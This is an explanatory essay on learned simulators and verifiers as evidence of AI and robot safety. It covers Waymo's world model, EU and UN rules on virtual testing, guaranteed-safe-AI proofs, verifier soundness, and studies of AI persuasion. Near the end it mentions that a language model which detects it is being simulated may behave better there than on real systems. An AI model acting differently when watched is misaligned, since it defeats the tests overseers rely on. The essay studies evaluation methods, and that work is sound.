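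Running a video model many times with different random noise estimates how much real outcomes vary by chance. This doesn't reveal gaps in what the model has learned, because a model trained only on successful grasps may show success every time. To estimate those gaps, developers use the same ensembles and error-predicting networks that supply uncertainty penalties in training. They can also measure how much a new scene differs from the training data, although a scene can look familiar even when the cause of its motion is new.

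A probability estimate is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check a robot simulator, a developer could run 100 rollouts from each of many starting scenes, pick the scenes where about 80 succeeded, and run the real robot once in each. If the simulator is calibrated, about 80% of these real attempts should succeed. Calibration alone doesn't make a simulator useful. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time overall, a simulator that gives every scene a 60% chance is calibrated, but it doesn't show where the policy is likely to fail.

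Recent evidence points mostly to overconfidence. In a calibrated world model, rollouts from the same starting point would differ from one another about as much as they differ from reality, because reality would look like one more rollout. In both of Amigo and colleagues' world models, rollouts differed less from one another than from reality, and much less in the small model. The overconfident judges of clinical AI tools and the uninformative error estimates for interatomic potentials are consistent with this.

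A poorly calibrated uncertainty estimate can still be useful. An uncertainty penalty, for example, only needs to be larger where the simulator is worse. Developers could use the same information to choose real tests. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator and reality differ most, instead of picking scenes at random. Developers would then have to give those trials less weight in the average, or the policy would look worse than it is.

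Certification needs many more real trials, because it relies on the attempts that the simulator passes with the most confidence. Checking a stated confidence of 90% to within about 3 points takes roughly 100 real trials. Checking that attempts rated 99.9% safe are that safe takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, as many as testing the policy directly.

### Simulated driving as evidence

Driverless cars show how companies and regulators use simulation when a failed test could kill someone. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving recordings, but Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) that its cars use.

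Engineers can control a simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and other vehicles, or describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data. A more efficient version handles longer scenes, such as a car waiting its turn in a narrow lane.

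Waymo also uses the model to replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods, which reconstruct a scene from the recording, produce visibly distorted images when the new route is too far from the original. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing views realistically. Realistic images don't show that the other drivers would have behaved as simulated, and nobody can rerun the original moment to check. Waymo could test the model's average accuracy by simulating many drives its cars did make and comparing the outcomes, but its announcement includes no such figures.

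The simulations are therefore good evidence when they expose a mistake that engineers can confirm, but weaker evidence when the car does well. For example, a car may swerve safely around a simulated elephant, but nobody has checked that simulation against a real elephant.

Waymo also has much more real evidence than any robotics laboratory. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by the time of the announcement. If a kind of crash had never happened in those miles, its rate would be below about 1 in 67 million miles by the rule of three. That bound would apply to the software and roads that produced those miles, and new software or a new city would weaken it.

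### What regulators require of virtual tests

The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), allow simulation as evidence but also require real tests. The approval authority must carry out or witness these tests, which include staying in lane, avoiding a pedestrian and reacting when another vehicle cuts in. The EU has amended the regulation since 2022.

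The regulation as adopted asks whether a simulator is credible for a particular use. It lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in question. Among other things, the manufacturer must

- compare simulated results with real ones and justify why the remaining gap is acceptable for the purpose of the test;
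- vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most;
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed;
- store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and make sure that any simulation involving chance can be repeated exactly.

A safety margin matters when the simulated result is close to a failure. If a simulated car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, but simulated stopping distances can be wrong by a metre, the result shouldn't count as a pass. The regulation sets no general accuracy threshold. Manufacturers propose one for each use, and the authority reviews their documents and may run its own physical tests.

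Some of these requirements are easy for a learned simulator to meet. For example, a diffusion model will repeat a simulation if the developer stores the random noise it started from. Others are much harder. The regulation requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, and the emulator trained without strong cyclones would have failed this standard. Manufacturers must also state the assumptions behind their models, which is straightforward for an equation describing a tyre but difficult for a network trained on millions of videos.

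Global rules for driverless vehicles now take a similar approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations vehicle forum adopted regulations in June 2026 that require simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that hold virtual testing tools to strict credibility criteria. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

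Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes UN Regulation 185, which requires assessors to check that the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests is sufficient to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading. But under the quoted wording, simulation is one part of the evidence, and a gap in one kind of test has to be covered by another.

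The rules are not yet in force everywhere. The United Nations (2026) circulated Regulation 185 to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The United States takes part under a separate treaty. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each member of that treaty uses its own national process to decide whether to adopt the rules.

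Regulators are still working out how to judge virtual tests. Summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe talks about letting simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. Open questions include how many levels of credibility to define, how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, and what qualifications assessors should have.

### Proving safety inside a model

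A simulation tests some possible outcomes, while a proof can cover every outcome that a world model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a standard that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states the property the system must have. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has that property, which may be a proof or a comparable assurance.

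Suppose the specification is that a car never hits a stationary obstacle ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed v needs v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ measures the grip between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 10 metres per second, it needs about 7.3 metres if μ is 0.7, a typical value for a dry road. A program that starts braking 8 metres from an obstacle at this speed is therefore provably safe in a model where μ is always 0.7. On a wet road with μ at 0.4, the car needs 12.7 metres and hits the obstacle, although the proof contains no mistake.

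The critics' main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that no proof covers errors in the model itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts this limit in its definition, where the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". It proposes a deliberately cautious model that, where feasible, allows for more than can really happen. The guarantee can also cover a set of models instead of one. In the driving example, the model could allow any grip from 0.3 to 0.8, and the car would then have to start braking 17 metres away. The proof would hold on both wet and dry roads, even if nobody knew the grip on a given day.

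According to the proposal, a world model doesn't have to be complete. To prove that a car stops in time, the model needs to include speed, distance and grip, but not the colour of the obstacle. This makes the approach plausible for narrow systems with well-understood physics.

The reply only partly solves the problem. On ice with a grip of 0.1, the car would need 51 metres, so a range that starts at 0.3 would still give a false pass. A range wide enough for ice would make the car brake so early on dry roads that few people would want to use it. A developer also has to know what to include. The range of possible tyre grip can be worked out from physics, but there is no complete list of what a person might do in a kitchen.

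Learned simulators are difficult to use in such proofs because a video model with billions of parameters is too large and complicated to analyse exhaustively. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that an agent learn a simpler symbolic model alongside its predictive one, and that the proof use the simpler model. The paper cites earlier research in which the gap between a learned model and its simplification could be measured. However, these measurements come from situations the agent has encountered, so new or rare situations remain a problem.

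A proof does change what has to be tested. Paired trials of a policy go out of date when the policy changes, but evidence that road grip stays between 0.3 and 0.8 stays useful for any car on the same roads. The car can also measure grip as it drives and slow down if grip falls below the range assumed in the proof. Rare conditions still take a lot of testing to find. If one trip in 10,000 involves ice, 3,000 test trips have a 74% chance of including none.

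## Do learned simulators bring dangerous domains within reach of cheap checking?

Learned simulators help most where a developer can test the best few candidates in reality, as in much of robotics, software and laboratory research. They help much less where a plan gets only one real attempt or where other people work against it. Results from 2026 suggest that AI can sometimes become strong in a domain without a verifier. If it couldn't, these limits on simulators would leave much of the sceptics' reassurance intact.

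### The case for sound verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati has developed the sceptical argument furthest. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe a loop in which a language model proposes plans and separate critics check them. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, while soft critics judge matters such as style. The loop releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. A language model can serve as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and his colleagues argue that it can't be a sound hard critic.

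Their scores for language models are now out of date. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of Blocks World problems, compared with about 35% for GPT-4. On a version with disguised names, o1-preview solved 317 of 600, and none of the older models in the comparison solved more than 5. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234.

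Plans still need a checker despite these results. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a sound plan checker, because a language model gives no guarantee that its plan works. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that most of the documented gains are on tasks with formal verifiers, whose verdicts shaped the models' training. On this view, some of the checking happens during training and improves the models' guesses. When a problem had no solution, the improved models still confidently produced impossible plans with elaborate false justifications.

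A learned verifier could replace the missing formal one only if it judged a capable system's plans correctly, and those are often the plans it has the least data on. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines world models that a language model writes as programs. Developers accept such a program once it predicts every step correctly in randomly sampled games. Random play mostly visits common early positions, but a good planner seeks out rare, deep ones, so a program can pass the test and still be wrong about the positions the planner reaches.

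*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured how much a bad simulator can lower a planner's score. The planner tried out action sequences in a simulator, then carried out the best one in the true environment. It scored 7.5 with a verified program as the simulator, the same as with the true environment. A simple rule with no planning scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. With a language model as the simulator, the planner scored 0.0. False predictions may not explain the whole drop, because the language model was so slow that the planner looked only two steps ahead instead of three, and some of the model's replies were unreadable.

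Extra search doesn't make up for a weak check either. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a language model on its own programs that had passed a check. A strict check with 8 attempts per problem beat a looser check with 32 attempts by 1.78 percentage points.

A pass is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when it took more attempts to get, because false passes make up a larger share of all passes when correct answers are rare. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found that those needing more attempts were wrong more often. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

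### How an unsound checker can guide search

The opposing view is that learned verifiers can be used to choose which candidates to try, even though they pass wrong ones, as long as real tests determine which to accept.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often a system submits a correct answer when it makes N attempts and submits one that its verifier accepted:

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

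Here s is the chance that an attempt passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is correct. If a tenth of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, then a is 0.09 and s is 0.135.

| Attempts | Correct submission, 5% false passes | Correct submission, no false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 51% | 61% |
| 50 | 67% | 99% |

With few attempts, the unsound verifier does almost as well as the sound one, but with many it levels off at 67% because a third of what it accepts is wrong.

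Real tests remove that ceiling. If the developer tries five accepted candidates in reality, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or 99.6%, compared with 41% for five candidates chosen without a verifier. This calculation assumes that the accepted candidates fail independently, which is often untrue. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A developer should therefore test candidates that differ from one another, so that they are less likely to all fail from the same flaw.

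Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if only real evaluations count towards the final conclusion, a bad simulator can waste tests but can't raise the chance of a false conclusion above the chosen limit. They also show a case where predictions count as measurements and the procedure always certifies the wrong candidate without running any real tests.

Ma and Zhao also show why a simulator's accuracy on ordinary candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on the one it scores highest. The simulator tends to overrate that winner, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If the errors average zero and typically measure 5 points, the winner among 1,000 candidates could score up to 26 points too high on average. Ma and Zhao therefore draw a pool of candidates, let the simulator choose one, and evaluate that one for real. Suppose each pool has 1,000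 candidates and a developer will tolerate a badly overrated winner 1% of the time. About 300 tests of winners without a failure would establish with 95% confidence that the simulator meets this limit. Testing candidates at random could take on the order of 100,000 tests.

Screening with a tested simulator cut the number of real evaluations 25-fold in a long campaign on machine-learning design tasks where every candidate's true result was already known. In a campaign of 100 designs, the reduction was 14-fold after counting the training and testing of the simulator. A simulator doesn't reduce real evaluations when the task is to prove which item on a fixed list of unrelated candidates is best, because every item then needs its own real evidence.

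The approach also depends on people keeping the simulator in its limited role. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) collected 5,227 designed proteins with laboratory results on whether they bound to their targets. A published set of computer filters separated binders from non-binders less accurately than any one of its thresholds did alone, yet another project had adopted the set as its measure of success. Requiring several predictors to agree didn't solve the problem in *ProtDBench* (2026), because different predictors picked out different binders and the requirement quickly ruled out good designs.

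Chance errors in the final test are easier to handle than errors that repeated tests share. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers AI systems that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves. If each test wrongly accepts a bad version up to a third of the time, a majority vote over 179 independent repeats keeps the chance of any false acceptance in 1,000 decisions below 5%. Repeating a learned judge doesn't give this protection, since its errors tend to recur.

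### Six domains compared

Whether this approach works in a domain depends on the records available to train a simulator and on what happens when a finalist fails. The table's entries are broad judgements, and individual tasks vary.

| Domain | Data on actions and outcomes | Speed of real feedback | Horizon | Do other people adapt? | Cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Plentiful logs; failures are easy to produce in a sandbox | Seconds | Dozens of commands | Rarely | Low in a sandbox, high for payments |
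| Robot manipulation | Growing, but mostly successes | Seconds to minutes, plus resets | Hundreds of steps | Rarely | Low, except near people |
| Driving | Very large, with few crashes | Seconds for a manoeuvre; millions of miles for crash rates | Seconds to minutes | Yes, within traffic rules | Possibly fatal |
| Weather | Decades of global records, with few extremes | Days | About two weeks | No | Low on most days, high for an evacuation |
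| Laboratory science | Good for a few problems, thin elsewhere | Days to years | One design or a long series of experiments | Rarely | Usually a wasted experiment |
| Strategic dealings with people | Few comparable cases; failures often stay private | Weeks to years | Months or longer | Yes, sometimes to defeat the plan | High and often irreversible |

A weather emulator can learn from weather records alone, because the weather doesn't respond to anyone's plans. A robot simulator also needs data on the results of actions, including the bad actions that most datasets leave out.

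Learned simulators may save the most in laboratory science, because each avoided experiment can save weeks and a failed one usually does little harm. Slow experiments also hold back dangerous research, but they offer less protection if a simulator can discard most of the failures beforehand. Testing the remaining candidates would still require a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, which remain possible points of control.

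In office software, real tests are so easy to run that a simulator often adds little. There is enough driving data to build a good simulator, but the errors that matter most are rare crashes, which a few real trials would almost never expose.

Strategic dealings with people rank worst on nearly every feature. Suppose a company uses a simulator to choose among 1,000 ways to conduct a takeover negotiation. It can't test the best five in the real negotiation, because the first attempt changes what the other side knows and wants. The simulator would have learned from past negotiations, and a competent opponent may behave differently once it notices the strategy. The top-scoring plan would also probably look better than it is, for the reason Ma and Zhao give, and the company couldn't run a series of real tests to correct the score. Video helps little because it doesn't show what people privately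 know. Kambhampati considers video-only world models the wrong bet, according to the show notes in Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*.

Some kinds of influence over people are much easier to check than a months-long negotiation. A short conversation with a stranger gives feedback within minutes, a failure does little harm, and thousands of these conversations can take place at once.

### Strong performance without a verifier for the task

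Sceptics and their opponents both tend to assume that AI becomes strong in a domain by practising against a verifier for that domain. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, recent progress has been sharply concentrated in domains with a sound verifier that takes few resources to run, and Wei's law similarly links progress to verification. Sceptics conclude that other domains are safe for now, while their opponents want to train the missing verifiers. If skills transferred between domains, the sceptics' conclusion would be weaker even if nobody trained another simulator.

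The best evidence of such transfer comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in live text conversations about British policy. The models were general-purpose chatbots prompted to provide information. They moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes. In a separate experiment, an AI model and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

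The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier research that likewise found that supplying many facts is one of the main ways AI persuades people. Broad knowledge and fast writing are general abilities, so the AI's advantage looks like transfer from training for other purposes.

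Persuasion did have some feedback, however. Earlier experiments with human participants had identified the information strategy that the researchers used, and developers train chatbots on human preferences, which may reward persuasive writing. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and were between strangers who had volunteered for paid surveys. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. These results provide little evidence about long plans against people who resist.

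A persuasion verifier also looks feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because transcripts paired with measured changes of opinion could help train persuasion models. Such records show how a person responded to each message and how much their opinion changed by the end, which is the kind of data a conversation simulator would need.

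Choosing experiments is a different case, because feedback exists but takes hours of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran every participant's experiments on one chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. To reach the same score, the best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5. With only eight tasks, that ratio is uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average AI run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

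The models can therefore do well when each check is expensive, by choosing better checks. This depends partly on predicting results without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task and the run's earlier results. By their fitted trend, models are about halfway between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Developers may not yet train for this skill directly, in which case it is a by-product of general progress.

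But AI research is close to the coding and machine-learning tasks on which developers already train models, so the skill did not have to transfer far. The tasks were also chosen to be easy to verify, and scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the second figure understates the model because the experts had access to scoring. In almost every run with hidden scoring, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often found public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly used its own training data, which often predicted the true score poorly. A model that can build a good check needs less help from people to enter a new domain.

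None of the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. This result doesn't distinguish the models from people, and it leaves open how well either would do on problems that require invention. *TasteVal* also didn't test the ability to choose which problems to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a related skill, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It scores a model by its agreement with experienced researchers' preferences, which people match about 77% of the time, so it can't show which proposals would have worked.

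### Searching for harmful behaviour without physical risk

Developers can use the same simulators to search for scenes in which a system does damage before it acts in the world. They then confirm the worst ones in a staged test, as Google DeepMind's robotics team did with its simulated hazards. An unsound simulator is good enough for this, because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary staged test.

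A simulator often doesn't have to predict consequences correctly to test whether an agent will take a harmful action. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an office agent, asked to free up disk space, will delete the only backup. The simulator has to produce a believable file system until the agent issues the command, and mistakes after that don't change the finding. Testing whether a robot arm will hit someone is more demanding, because the simulator must predict the arm's movement correctly. Optimism bias is dangerous here, since the simulator may show the arm passing safely when it would really make contact.

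A simulator can also search far more scenes than a laboratory could stage. Suppose a robot behaves dangerously in one scene in 10,000. At the pace of the 2,500-attempt evaluation that took 100 hours, staging 100,000 scenes would take 4,000 hours and reveal about 10 hazards. If a simulator flagged 100 of those scenes, including all 10 hazards, staging only the flagged scenes would take four hours. Even if the flagged scenes included only five of the hazards, the developer would find five failures to fix with a small fraction of the effort.

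The five missed scenes would be hard to find, because a random sample of 300 scenes that the simulator judged safe would almost certainly include none of them. A language model that can detect that it is in a simulation may also behave better there than on a real system, so developers need to rerun some of the apparently safe cases in real software.

Simulated people could also help developers test AI systems for manipulation. Researchers now measure manipulation by letting AI systems persuade real people, which limits the harms they can ethically test. With simulated people, developers could screen many models and instructions for manipulative tactics, then confirm a few findings with informed volunteers. The simulated people would have to respond like real ones, which requires records of real conversations and their effects. But the same records would also help someone train a more manipulative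 system. Hackenburg and colleagues released summary measurements and 24 example conversations instead of the full set.

Developers have some advantages over attackers in using such simulators. A developer can run real tests openly and retrain the system after each discovery, while someone planning a one-off attack can't rehearse against the real target without risking detection. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the developer missed, and can also search with little effort where real tests are easy to run, as in ordinary software. The developer's clearest advantage is that it can search for flaws before release, when nobody else has the system.
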